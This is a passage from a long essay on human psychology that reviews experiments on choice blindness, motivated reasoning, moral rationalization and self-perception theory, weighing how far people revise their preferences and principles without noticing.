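| Current moral issues (2012) | about 50% |
| Election issues (2013) | 22% |

These percentages are only roughly comparable, because the researchers counted different things. People immediately objected to only 14% of the jam switches. The rest of the 33% came from people who said later that they had noticed, or who only remarked that the jam tasted different the second time. In the election study, a switch counted as noticed only if the person corrected the answer.

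### Choosing the other face next time

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether defending a face they had rejected affects people's later preferences. They had 40 people choose one face from each of fifteen pairs. Each person explained six of the choices, and in three of those six the experimenter had switched the cards. After each explanation, the participant rated both faces. Participants then chose again from all fifteen pairs, without any switches, and finally rated every face separately.

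Participants chose the same face again in 93% of the unswitched pairs but only 57% of the switched pairs. When they hadn't noticed the switch, they chose the same face 44% of the time and the one they had originally rejected 56%.

Participants also gave higher final ratings to faces they had first rejected if the experimenter had passed them off as chosen. These faces averaged 5.2 out of 10, compared with 4.6 for the other rejected faces. Ratings of the faces participants had actually preferred hardly fell. Sharot found the same pattern.

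Chen and Risen's objection to free-choice experiments doesn't apply to the comparison between 93% and 57%, because the experimenters decided which choices to reverse. The 44% is less secure, because people may have missed the switch mainly in pairs where they had no strong preference, and they might have wavered over those pairs anyway.

People also spend longer looking at the face they have to talk about, and familiarity alone can make things more attractive. Johansson and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with two groups of 20. One group went through the usual trick without the ratings. In the other, the experimenter openly handed each person either the face they had chosen or the one they had rejected, to look at for ten seconds.

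| | Same choice again after holding the chosen face | Same choice again after holding the rejected face |
|---|---|---|
| Believed they had chosen the face in hand | 83% | 62% |
| Knew which face they had chosen | 88% | 78% |

Looking at the rejected face made people somewhat less consistent, but the difference could have been due to chance. Being fooled had a larger effect. Johansson and colleagues conclude that mere exposure can't be the mechanism, which is a bit strong for an experiment this size. The difference between 62% and 78% only just reached statistical significance, and the test treated 120 choices as independent although they came from 40 people. Exposure could account for part of the effect. Believing they had made the choice probably accounts for much of the rest.

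Everyone who fell for the trick also had to explain the choice, so these experiments can't separate the effect of believing something false from the effect of defending it.

### A political opinion a week later

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tried to separate the two in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They recruited 140 participants for their first experiment and 232 for their second, all at Lund University. On a tablet, participants marked how far they agreed with twelve political statements, on a line from 0 to 100. One statement was that every elementary school pupil should be offered free help with homework.

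The experimenter then went back over four of the answers with each participant. The software had moved two of these answers across the midpoint, so that agreement became disagreement or the reverse. Half of the participants read out the statement and said what their mark meant. The others also had to say why they held that view. Participants could press a button to change an answer, and the experimenter pointed this out to anyone who hesitated. In both experiments, participants corrected about half of the false answers and accepted the rest.

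They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The experimenters didn't reveal the trick until then. Combining the two experiments gives roughly these average shifts for the answers people had accepted, in points away from their original view:

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Only confirmed the false answer | 20 | 10 |
| Also gave reasons for it | 30 | 20 |

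Minutes later, about 70% of the altered answers that people had accepted had crossed the midpoint to the other side of the issue. After a week, 41% were still across it in the first experiment and 47% in the second, compared with 12% and 17% of the unaltered answers.

These are big changes for something that took a minute or two. Nobody gave the participants new arguments, and they spent the week in between as usual. But the figures cover only the answers that people accepted, which they had been less sure of to begin with. In the first experiment, average confidence was 56 out of 100 for accepted answers and 70 for corrected ones. Loosely held opinions might have drifted a little anyway.

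Comparing all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the untouched ones is safer because the software chose at random which answers to alter. On average, the altered answers moved about 13 points further than the untouched ones in the first experiment and 12 in the second. A week later, the differences were about 5 and 7 points. The false feedback therefore had an effect that partly lasted, but its average effect on the people who receive it is much smaller than the table suggests.

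The evidence about giving reasons has a similar weakness. Strandberg and colleagues found that giving reasons added about 10 points to the shift when people accepted a false answer, with a 95% interval from 3 to 16. Across all the false answers, including the ones people corrected, it added only about 3 points in each experiment, which could easily be chance. People who had to explain themselves also corrected slightly more of the false answers, 53% against 44% in the first experiment and 56% against 46% in the second. Those who still accepted a false answer may therefore have already been easier to sway.

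Giving reasons for a view they don't hold may lead some people to notice the mismatch and stop, while others talk themselves further into the view.

Strandberg and colleagues found that explanations in the second experiment lasted a minute and a half on average, and that people who talked longer about an answer they accepted didn't shift their views any more than people who talked briefly. If each new argument persuaded people a little more, longer explanations should have gone with bigger shifts. Perhaps saying any reason aloud commits a person to the view. People who eventually corrected an answer did shift more if they had taken longer over it, and Strandberg and colleagues had the impression that many of them began to argue for the false answer before backing out. All the explanations were spoken, so we can't tell from these experiments whether written ones would have the same effect.

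The effect doesn't always spread to related opinions. Before the 2016 American election, Strandberg and other colleagues had people compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on twelve leadership traits, such as analytic ability and trustworthiness, then moved many of the more extreme ratings towards the middle. Most participants accepted the result and explained why they were so moderate. One Trump supporter said, "I'd like to think I'm a little moderate." But their ratings of how competent each candidate was overall, and how much they favoured each one, were no different from those of a control group.

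### Choice error and choice change

Suppose a shopper picks the grapefruit jam, gets the cinnamon-apple jam instead, and says she prefers it because it is less bitter. Her explanation can be read in two ways.

On the choice-error reading, she still prefers grapefruit. She is wrong about which jam she chose, so she credits herself with a taste she doesn't have. If this happens often, a sincere and well-argued statement of what someone wants can be false, and the person's original choice is the better guide to their tastes.

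On the choice-change reading, she is right that she now prefers cinnamon-apple but wrong to think that she preferred it all along. Her preferences are less stable than she believes, and she can't tell that one of them has just changed. This would be an unnoticed revision, though only of a preference between jams.

She has a false belief about the past on either reading. The philosopher Dominic Lopes suggested in 2014 that people come to prefer a face because they falsely believe they chose it. If so, the preference changes after the error about the choice, perhaps within seconds.

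People's later choices should help decide between the readings. Participants in the face experiment should have returned to their first favourite nearly every time if they had only been wrong about their choices, and picked the new face nearly every time if their preferences had fully reversed. When they hadn't noticed the switch, they picked the new face 56% of the time, which is close to chance. Some preferences may have reversed while others didn't, or people may have become unsure.

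The political experiments had a similar result. Strandberg and colleagues report that just after the trick, people's answers were on average about halfway between their original view and the false one. They suggest that people combined their memory of their own answer with the mark on the tablet, giving each about equal weight. If so, the new ratings don't necessarily mean that anyone now cares more or less about homework help. Someone who can't quite remember their opinion might reasonably use their last recorded answer as a guide.

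A memory experiment supports part of this account. In *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015) had 37 people choose one face from each of 36 pairs and switched eight of the choices. Participants could press a button to say they preferred the other face. About fifteen minutes later, they saw pairs containing a face from the first task and a similar new one. They had to pick the face they had seen before and say whether they had chosen it.

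Participants recognised the faces with about 90% accuracy whether or not they had noticed a switch, so a failure to take in the faces doesn't explain why people miss switches. But when they hadn't noticed the switch, they correctly remembered which face they had chosen only 44% of the time, compared with 73% when they had noticed it and 78% when there was no switch.

Outside the laboratory, we normally believe people who say what they prefer and can give reasons for it, even if they said something else last month. It would be odd to tell a friend who has stopped liking coffee that she is deceived about her tastes. This is a point in favour of choice change. Still, an attitude that comes from giving reasons may not guide people for long. In a 1993 study by Wilson and Dolores Kraft, people who listed reasons for how their romantic relationship was going changed their assessment of it. Earlier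 work by Wilson and colleagues had found that people predicted the future of their relationship better if nobody had asked them for reasons.

At least some of the accepted political answers seem better described as choice change, since the shift was still there after a week and people had no obvious reason to keep up a mistake. But these answers were about particular policies. In the 2012 study, people also accepted reversed versions of general moral principles, but the experimenters explained the trick soon afterwards, so nobody knows whether any principle would have stayed reversed. Strandberg and colleagues leave open whether people could become more altruistic or patriotic by arguing for false reports of their own values.

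### Strong views and familiar things

Strength of opinion affects whether people accept a false answer, and one could object that they do so only when they had no real opinion to begin with. In both of the 2018 experiments, people were more likely to correct answers that were extreme and that they felt sure of. In the second, people who did well on a short test of careful reasoning were also more likely to make corrections.

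Strong opinions don't reliably protect people from missing a switch. In the 2012 study, nearly a third of the switches went unnoticed even when people had marked the end of the scale. In a later study, Strandberg and colleagues used blunt, divisive statements, and participants still corrected only 58% of the altered answers. One woman had rated her support for bringing back a tax on the rich at 93%. The software changed it to 15%, and she explained that "just because you earn more money you shouldn't get punished for that."

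Self-rated political involvement didn't predict how often people corrected answers in the 2018 experiments. In the 2012 study, people who called themselves politically active corrected more answers about current issues, but not about general principles.

Johansson and colleagues argue that participants must have had real preferences, because they chose so consistently when nobody interfered. That is fair, although the 93% consistency rate may slightly overstate how strong those preferences were at first. In those trials too, participants had held the photo they had chosen and explained what they liked about the face, which could have strengthened a weak preference.

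People notice more switches when the material is familiar. In a study Strandberg mentions, children choosing between branded chocolates detected 80% of switches. In another, which Pärnamets and colleagues describe, people reported how often they had done things like cheating in tests or stealing kitchen utensils, and caught about 85% of the changes researchers made to their reports. People presumably remember what they have done more easily than where they put a mark on a line.

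The father knows which job he took, and nobody could persuade him that he had turned it down. But he might be easier to persuade about how strongly he used to feel about being home for dinner. If a colleague told him, "You always said the career had to come first for a few years," he might well start explaining why.

### Politeness and secret detection

Participants may also notice the switch but say nothing, because it is uncomfortable to tell a researcher that the survey is wrong. A polite person might play along and then give the same account when asked again.

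The American election study gives some support to this worry. People who took part face to face corrected only 12% of the altered ratings, while those who took part online, with no experimenter to embarrass, corrected 41%. However, the online version also told people more explicitly to check their ratings, and Strandberg suggests that people are used to websites going wrong but not to ink moving on paper.

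Several findings suggest that politeness doesn't fully explain why people defend choices they did not make. People who score high on scales of compliance or social desirability don't miss more switches. People's explanations for false choices are also about as emotional, specific and certain as their explanations for real ones. In the survey studies, people could easily save face by saying they had misread the question, and those who corrected an answer nearly always gave this explanation.

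Researchers have also looked for signs that people detect the switch without admitting it. In a computerised version of the task with faces, people's pupils widened when they reported a switch, as pupils tend to do in surprise. When people reported nothing, their pupils and eye movements looked the same as on ordinary trials. Johansson and colleagues take this as strong evidence that these people were unaware of the change. The result makes it unlikely that they were pretending, at least for faces on a screen. Johansson and colleagues also use it to argue against cognitive dissonance as an explanation, since people who felt a conflict between what they wanted and what they got should have shown some sign of it.

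They also argue, less convincingly, that people who didn't report the switch were unlikely to have secretly noticed it and been trying to please the experimenter, since preferences shifted less when people had reported it. But someone who noticed the switch and kept quiet out of politeness might well go on trying to please the experimenter in the next round.

People who miss a switch may still have some access to how they chose. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment, but for some of the choices a trained interviewer helped participants recall the moment of choosing and describe it in detail. Participants then detected 80% of the switches. The interview also made them spend more time on the choice, and this alone may have fixed it in their memory. Either way, they could often tell their own choice from a false one when somebody had them recall how they made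 it, instead of asking them to justify whatever they were holding.

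## How motivated reasoning bends principles

The shoppers and voters who defended choices they hadn't made gave their reasons after the fact. People also look for reasons before they act, and those reasons can allow them to go ahead. The father read about child development in the weeks before he accepted the job. If he had found nothing reassuring, he might have turned it down.

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Kunda argued that people can't simply believe whatever they want. They try to build a case that "would persuade a dispassionate observer", and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. They feel objective because they don't notice that their wish influenced which facts came to mind. If they had wanted the opposite conclusion, they might have built an equally good case for it.

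The father can believe that the quality of time with children matters more than the quantity, because plenty of sensible people say so. He could hardly persuade himself that small children don't notice when a parent is away.

### Building a respectable case

What people want to believe can influence the question they start with. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich suggested that people ask whether they *can* believe a welcome conclusion, but whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one. The father needs only one decent article to decide that he can believe a few good hours are enough, and only one dissenting expert to decide that he doesn't have to believe his absence will do harm.

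The father then searches his memory. In 1990 Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong led some students to believe that outgoing people tend to succeed, and others that reserved people do. Each group more readily remembered times they had behaved in the way they believed led to success. The father might likewise remember a Saturday at the lake more easily than the bedtimes he missed.

People's wishes also affect when they stop looking for evidence. In a 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, students tested their saliva for an invented enzyme deficiency, using a strip of paper that never changed colour. Students who believed that an unchanged strip meant they were ill waited longer before accepting the result than those who believed it meant they were healthy, and more of them repeated the test.

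People also judge unwelcome evidence more strictly. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) gave 48 students, half for the death penalty and half against, two studies of whether it deters murder. The studies reached opposite conclusions, and the experimenters varied which research method went with which conclusion. Both groups thought the study supporting their own view was better conducted. In 2019, Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments on this kind of political bias and found an average correlation of about 0.25, much the same for liberals and conservatives.

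Wanting to be accurate reduces bias, but apparently only if the wish comes early enough. Kunda describes experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people showed less bias if they knew, before seeing the evidence, that they would have to justify their judgements to others. Learning this after seeing the evidence, but before giving their judgement, made no difference.

### Steering attention

Kunda did not address how the brain represents such wishes. In *Valence & Beliefs* (2023), Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who models the brain, proposes a mechanism. He starts from the observation that wishful thinking has limits. For example, nobody keeps opening an empty wallet expecting to find it full of cash. In his model, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects its beliefs when a prediction fails. Desires do not directly influence that correction.

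Desires influence what people look at, read and think about, and so which evidence their beliefs have to fit. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He couldn't just decide to believe it, but he could search for news stories about violent socialists, read the first fifty, and avoid thinking about how he had picked them. He would then come to believe it through ordinary learning.

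*Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* has an example of the same limit. An investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day feels bad whenever the arrow is red. The investor never starts to see a red arrow as green, but can stop checking.

Byrnes also gives a toy model of how this works within a single train of thought. Suppose he wants to open a coconut. He starts with the ending, "and then the coconut is open", and searches for a beginning that would plausibly lead to it. The appeal of a thought is roughly the sum of the appeal of its parts, so the pleasant ending makes every thought in the search more attractive. With made-up numbers, if the ending is worth +3 and the effort -1, each thought totals +2 and he carries on.

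Now suppose he has designed a widget and tries to imagine how it might fail. Each thought ends with the widget failing, which is worth perhaps −3 to him. The same −1 for effort brings the total to −4, so he will take any excuse to stop. In the same way, the father can happily spend an hour working out how the children might thrive while he travels, but only half a minute on how they might not.

Anxiety is an exception. A parent whose teenager is late home imagines one accident after another, though none of these thoughts is pleasant. Byrnes attributes this to a separate, involuntary kind of attention, like the attention people pay to an itch. He also thinks quick feedback teaches people to avoid motivated reasoning. Hardly anyone deceives themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. People seldom get such quick feedback on their moral principles.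 A father who has misjudged what he owes his children may not find out for fifteen years, if ever.

Byrnes suggests that how people feel about a thing helps determine which category they put it in. Someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may say that Scientology isn't really a religion. If the father believes that a parent must never neglect his children, he can keep that principle word for word while he gradually stops counting weeks away from home as neglect. He would then truthfully report that he has never changed his mind about neglect.

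Byrnes doesn't test this theory with an experiment. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* proposes a rival theory in which each person has two planners, one for feeling good now and one, which evolved more recently, for the long term. In this theory, someone playing a computer game at ten in the evening thinks "this turn isn't a very natural stopping point" because the short-term planner is trying out thoughts until one satisfies the long-term planner. The theory fits the gamer well, but one reader objected that it fits less well for a gambler who overrates his lottery ticket, since it isn't obvious what the gambler gains in the short term.

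### Different starting points

Much of the evidence for motivated reasoning has another possible explanation, which psychologists were already arguing for in the 1970s. People may reach conclusions that suit them because their existing beliefs make those conclusions look more likely. Most people have good reason to think they are healthy, so the students whose test strips suggested an illness had grounds to repeat the test even if they had no feelings about the result. Schwitzgebel and Ellis make a similar point when they imagine an ice-cream industry study finding that eating lots of ice cream adds three years to your life, which a reader would be sensible to search for flaws.

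Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how far apart reasonable people can end up. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, uses the example of two hypotheses about the climate: that it is changing dramatically, or that this is a hoax. Suppose that a major hurricane has a probability of 0.7 in a given year if the climate is changing and 0.4 if it isn't. A hurricane strikes. Someone who had put the probability of climate change at 0.3 should now put it at

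(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.43

Someone who started at 0.7 should now be at 0.80. Both people have responded correctly to the same hurricane, and one of them still thinks the hoax is more likely.

Rigoli accepts that people reason in this way, but thinks it is only the first stage. In his model, people unconsciously work out how probable each hypothesis is, then unconsciously choose which one to believe according to what they expect to gain or lose by believing it. Suppose a person's first stage gives climate change a probability of only 0.2. Believing in it is worth 10 to them if it is true and 2 if it is false. The expected value of believing it is

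10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6

If believing that climate change is a hoax has an expected value of 2, the person will sincerely believe that it is real, even though they have unconsciously judged this unlikely. Rigoli compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the reward for being right would be so great. He assumes that the value of a reward levels off, so that a large enough reward cannot make people believe just anything.

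The model doesn't predict that people generally believe what they would like to be true. If children need only a few good hours, the father's children will be fine whether he believes it or not, so their welfare gives him no more reason to believe it than not to. But believing it gives him permission to take the job. Rigoli notes that the evidence for general optimism is mixed, and he relies more on experiments in which one kind of mistake has worse consequences than another. Adam Harris and colleagues (2009) asked people how likely a child was to pick a poisonous apple in an orchard. People gave higher estimates when the child's father could still put up a fence after hearing their answer than when he could do nothing. Rigoli takes this as some of the best evidence that motives affect belief, though people may also have given a higher number to tell the father to build the fence.

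In Rigoli's account, the person has a fair estimate somewhere in their mind but ends up believing something else. In Byrnes's account, the estimate itself is skewed because the person never saw the other evidence. Tetlock's results fit Byrnes's account better, since the wish to be accurate came too late to help, although his participants had no preferred conclusion. The German study of pandemic memories fits Rigoli's account better, since people remembered more accurately when they were paid to. Both processes probably occur.

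### What can become of a principle

In an example from Schwitzgebel and Ellis, a newspaper seller gives a customer a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. The customer notices and keeps it. She tells herself that the seller is a fool, that some of the papers he sold her last week were wet, and that almost everyone keeps extra change. If she had seen someone else do it, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

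Afterwards, her principle about extra change could be in any of the following conditions.

| What has happened | What she now believes | What she does at the next wrong change |
|---|---|---|
| She made an exception once | People should return extra change | Returns it |
| She reads the principle more narrowly | People should return it to sellers who treat them well | Depends on the seller |
| She has replaced the principle | People may keep whatever they are given | Keeps it |

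The customer's standard for later cases changes only if she narrows her principle or adopts a new one. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe how this might happen. She later sees Julio keep extra change at a café. She remembers that it was all right for her to do the same, sees no relevant difference, and concludes that it is all right for him. She has nothing to gain from Julio's money, and her reasoning is now consistent and unbiased, but she would have condemned him if she had never kept the $20.

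As with the father's promotion, only a later case could show which of these had happened.

### A coin and a button

In the 1990s Daniel Batson and colleagues had participants assign one task to themselves and another to a stranger. One task earned tickets for a prize draw, and the other was dull and earned nothing. Participants decided alone and were told that the stranger, who didn't exist, would think the tasks had been assigned by chance. In a 1997 experiment with 20 participants, the experimenters told them that most people considered a coin flip the fairest method, and provided a coin.

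Ten participants flipped the coin, and nine of them gave themselves the better task. The chance of a fair coin favouring the participant in at least nine of ten flips is about 1%. Participants who hadn't flipped the coin took the better task about as often. Yet among those who took the better task, the ones who had flipped the coin rated their decision as more moral than the ones who hadn't.

Different prior beliefs can't explain this, because beliefs don't affect how a coin lands. Some participants may have flipped again when they lost, or decided only afterwards which side counted as theirs. Batson and colleagues later labelled the sides of the coin to rule out the second possibility, and most people who flipped still ended up with the outcome that favoured them. When participants sat facing a mirror, the results among those who flipped were about even. All these groups were small, so the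 mirror result in particular needs caution.

Batson's participants made an exception to their principle of fairness. Hardly any of them said that taking the better task for oneself was the moral thing to do, and they would have had no use for the coin if they had given up on fairness. Some may also have known they were cheating. The experiment shows a gap between principle and conduct, but no sign that participants revised the principle to fit what they did.

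In the "moral wiggle room" experiments, people could avoid finding out whether their principle applied. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) had one person, the "dictator", choose between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and another person $1, and option B, which paid them $5 each. When dictators knew both people's payments, 74% chose B.

In another version, dictators still got $6 for A and $5 for B, but they didn't know what the other person would get. There was an equal chance that the other person would get $1 from A and $5 from B, as before, or $5 from A and $1 from B. In the second case, A was better for both people. Dictators could find out which case applied for free by clicking a button, but about 44% didn't. When the payoffs were actually the same as in the first version, 63% of dictators chose A, compared with 26% when everyone knew the payoffs.

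These samples were small too, but this is the best-replicated of the moral experiments described here. In 2023 Linh Vu and colleagues combined 56 comparisons covering more than 6,500 participants. On average, 40% of people avoided the information when they could, and people with that option made the generous choice 15.6 percentage points less often than when the experimenters told them the facts.

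The button fits Byrnes's account well. Dictators can't believe that taking $6 is harmless once they see that it costs the other person $4, but they can choose not to look. But this needn't involve a false belief, because people who don't click know they are missing information. Dana and colleagues concluded, more sceptically, that many people who share don't especially care about fair outcomes and mainly dislike appearing selfish, to themselves or to others. Such people have no principle of fairness to bend. For people who do have one, the experiment shows at most that they made an exception to it, because the game ends before they judge another case.

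### Two names on a footbridge

In *The motivated use of moral principles* (2009), Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro and colleagues studied which principle people appeal to when asked whether it would be right to push a man into the path of a runaway trolley to save a hundred people. In one version, the man was named Tyrone Payton and the hundred were members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he was named Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The first name suggests a Black man and the second a white one, though the second also suggests wealth.

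Liberals were more willing to sacrifice Chip than Tyrone, and more likely to endorse the general principle that saving more lives justifies the act. More conservative participants showed no such difference. In another experiment, conservatives were more accepting of unintended civilian deaths in war when the dead were Iraqis than when they were Americans, while liberals showed no significant difference.

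Prior beliefs could explain part of this. A liberal might think that a long history of treating Black lives as expendable makes sacrificing Tyrone worse, which is at least a moral reason. But then the person isn't judging only by how many lives are saved, even if that is the principle they state.

Uhlmann and colleagues also gave people both versions of the footbridge case, one after the other. Liberals again judged the first case differently depending on the man's name, but then judged the second consistently with the first. They apparently treated the principle they had just used as general and accepted what it implied. Those who read about Chip first therefore judged Tyrone's case by a standard they might not have adopted if they had read about Tyrone first.

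This goes further than Batson's coin, because the principle carried over to a new case. It resembles the customer's verdict on Julio. But people judged both cases in one sitting, and most probably already believe both that numbers matter and that one shouldn't kill an innocent person. Emphasising one of these beliefs for a few minutes is very different from giving up the other. As in the admissions experiment, people were choosing among standards they already had.

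In a related 2005 study, Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen had people choose between a man and a woman for police chief, one streetwise and the other well educated. People tended to treat whichever quality the man had as important. When they had to commit to criteria before learning about the candidates, the preference for the man disappeared.

### Philosophers and their principles

In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether professional philosophers hold moral principles more steadily than academics in other fields and people outside universities. Participants judged pairs of moral cases in different orders, then said whether they accepted related general principles.

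One such principle was the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than causing a death as a foreseen side effect. In the usual example, pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley uses his death as a means, while diverting the trolley onto a side track where it kills one person does not. People who consider the push first tend to judge the diversion more harshly than people who consider the diversion first, so they see less difference between the two cases.

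Philosophers were as susceptible to the order of the cases as the other groups. The order also affected which general principles they later endorsed, in a direction that made their earlier verdicts look consistent. In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman again found order effects on philosophers' judgements. Asking them to pause and consider other versions of the case didn't reduce the effects, and philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand were no less susceptible.

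Of the experiments described here, this one looks most like the replacement of a principle, because people gave different answers to a question about the principle itself. However, nobody had anything to gain from either answer, except perhaps the comfort of being consistent. Fitting principles to one's verdicts on cases is also a respectable method in philosophy, and it goes wrong here only because the verdicts depended on the order of the cases, which is irrelevant. Each participant saw the cases in one order and stated their principles once, so the experiment compares groups and can't show that any particular philosopher gave up a principle or that a new one lasted.

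Schwitzgebel and Ellis use these results to argue more broadly that philosophers probably rationalize as much as anyone. Moral questions matter to people, can rarely be settled by proof, and depend on many small judgements about what seems plausible, and a preference can bias each of those judgements. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect against this, since clever people are better at spotting weak arguments but also better at finding arguments for what they want. For example, an ethicist who wants to steal a library book could probably use any of several moral theories to justify it.

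In 2014, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested part of this idea by comparing what professors said was right with what they did. Ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields all showed a similar low-to-moderate match. Ethicists should have shown an unusually close match if they were especially good at bending their principles to fit their behaviour, or if they discovered moral truths and then lived by them. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that training in ethics makes people bend their principles either more or less.

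Some people also accept principles they would rather not accept. Schwitzgebel and Ellis mention readers convinced by Peter Singer's argument that the well-off should give most of their wealth to charity, a conclusion that presumably few of them wanted to reach. And a person who first accepted a principle for bad reasons may later find good ones, and then the bad reasons no longer count against it.

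### Bias that people admit to

Kunda and many later psychologists assumed that people don't know when a wish has influenced their reasoning. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found an exception. They asked 122 American adults in one study and 225 in another about beliefs such as whether God exists or whether people have free will. Participants felt more justified in holding a belief if they thought holding it was morally good, even accounting for how much evidence they thought they had. They sometimes held beliefs while admitting that the evidence was lacking.

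In later experiments, Cusimano and Lombrozo induced this kind of moral bias in participants, who recognised its influence on their judgement and approved of it. The participants also no longer showed the usual tendency to see other people as more biased than themselves.

These were beliefs about facts, so the studies don't show whether people would notice a principle shifting. But they do mean that someone can be aware of taking a biased step towards a new principle. A mother who refuses to believe the worst of her son may know exactly what she is doing and consider it her duty. The father could similarly admit that he gave the reassuring article more credit than it deserved, and say that he did it for the family's security. He might still be wrong about what he wanted.

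## When it is reasonable to infer one's values from one's actions

If the father distrusts his own account of what he wanted, he can look at what he did instead. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people often do this, at least when their feelings are weak or unclear. Bem imagined asking a man whether he likes brown bread. The man supposes that he does, since he is always eating it.

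Bem proposed self-perception theory in 1967 as a rival to cognitive dissonance. He described Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment to people who had not taken part, and asked them to guess how much one of the men had enjoyed the tasks. They guessed that a man who praised the tasks for one dollar had liked them more than a man who did so for twenty. The observers had no discomfort to reduce, so the pattern can arise without any. But that doesn't prove the men themselves reasoned this way, because unlike the observers, they had just spent an hour on the tasks and could remember it.

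### The meeting and the storm

Bayes' theorem, which Rigoli applied to hurricanes, also shows when this kind of inference is sound. A woman is 50% sure that she cares strongly about a campaign to save the local library. One evening she skips its meeting. She thinks she would skip a meeting 20% of the time if she cared strongly and 60% of the time if she didn't. With C for caring strongly and S for skipping, her new confidence should be

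P(C | S) = P(S | C) × P(C) / P(S) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.25

Now suppose there was a storm that evening, and it would have kept her at home 90% of the time whether she cared or not. The sum becomes

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5

She has learned nothing about herself. If she forgets the storm and uses the figures for an ordinary evening, she will drop to 25% for no good reason.

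Most pressures are weaker than this. A milder storm might keep her at home 70% of the time if she cared and 90% if she didn't, so her confidence should fall to 44%. How much she knew beforehand also matters. If she has volunteered for ten years and starts out 95% sure that she cares, skipping a meeting on a fine evening should lower her confidence only to 86%. This fits Bem's condition that people rely on their behaviour when they have little other evidence.

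Someone who keeps missing an activity she thought she valued may infer that she cares about it less than she believed. If she reasons well, this changes only her belief about her values, not the values themselves. But she may misread her absences, perhaps repeatedly, and start to behave like someone who doesn't care.

Whether people remember the storm may depend on what they focus on. Wegner and Finstuen (1977) found that observers who focused on the person acting attributed the act to that person's own motives, while those who focused on the situation attributed it to outside ones. They linked the first kind of judgement to people who are looking at themselves from the outside. A woman who asks herself what sort of person skips a meeting is focusing on herself, so she may overlook the storm as a reason for her absence.

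The 39-laboratory replication gives another reason for doubt. If the students were inferring their attitudes from their essays, those given little choice should have taken into account that they were told to write them, and their attitudes should have changed less than the others' did. They did not change less. But if the students were persuaded by their own arguments, they weren't making Bem's inference.

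*Dissonance and self-perception* (1977) proposes that self-perception theory covers acts within the range of positions a person finds acceptable, and dissonance theory covers acts outside it. In the experiment, some participants could blame any discomfort they felt on something external. Those who endorsed a position they found unacceptable changed their attitudes no more than participants given little choice. Those who endorsed an acceptable position changed more than the low-choice participants, as one would expect if the change didn't require discomfort. The result needs caution, because the comparison with low-choice participants failed in the large replication, at least for positions students disliked. But the division makes sense of the library example, because skipping one meeting is well within what a committed campaigner could accept.

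### A useful fiction

In Bem's example, a man is trying to explain why he eats brown bread. Cushman defends the stranger idea that people also make up beliefs and desires that had no part in causing an act, adopt them, and are usually better off for it.

He starts from the fact that instincts, habits and social norms often lead people to act without working out what they want and how to get it. But all three develop through trial and error. Natural selection shaped instincts, rewards shape habits, and communities tend to keep norms that serve them well. The actions they produce are therefore, on average, a decent guide to what is worth doing, even when the person has no idea why.

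Reasoning can't directly use the guidance an instinct provides, because reasoning works with beliefs and desires, and an instinct is only a push towards an act. Rationalization converts the instinct into a belief or desire. Suppose someone who doesn't know that snakes can be venomous jumps back from one by instinct. When she asks herself why, she concludes that snakes are dangerous, or that she wants to keep away from them. Her explanation is false, because neither thought caused the jump. But the belief is true and the desire is useful, and she can now use them to plan a safer walk or warn a child.

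She could also have concluded that snakes shoot crossbows, which would explain the jump equally well. Cushman uses Bayes' rule to show why she doesn't. With d for desires, b for beliefs and a for the act,

P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is how likely the act would be from someone with those desires and beliefs, and the second is how plausible they were to begin with. Since she knows that animals can't use crossbows, that explanation starts with almost no plausibility. Cushman doesn't claim that people carry out this calculation, only that simpler mental habits may come close to it.

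He expects people to disregard acts that they can easily explain as mistakes. Someone who leaps away from a rubber snake is more likely to blame their reflexes than to start fearing rubber, since the reflex would have fired whether or not the object was dangerous. He leaves open how people decide which acts to discount.

Inferring beliefs and values from one's actions makes it possible to reason flexibly about new situations. Similarly, most people know 25 + 25 by heart but have to work out 26 + 52, and addition is slower than recalling a memorised answer but works for every sum. In Fiji, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women from eating certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic. A woman who only obeys the taboo avoids eating them herself. If she also concludes that the seafood is poisonous, she can work out that she shouldn't feed it to a sick relative either.

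Inferring desires from actions is harder to justify than inferring beliefs, and desires matter more for the unnoticed revision of one's values. Habits and reasoning both start from the same basic rewards, so a man who habitually eats cake gains little by concluding that he likes cake. Cushman answers that habits can reveal useful intermediate goals. A tennis player who keeps rushing to the net after her serve might adopt "serve and volley" as a deliberate aim. This gives her a better means of winning points without changing how much she wants to win them.

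For habits, then, the argument shows how people might improve their plans, but it gives much less support to changing a lasting value. Norms could provide more support for such a change, because people sometimes come to value for its own sake what a norm requires.

### Objections to the useful fiction

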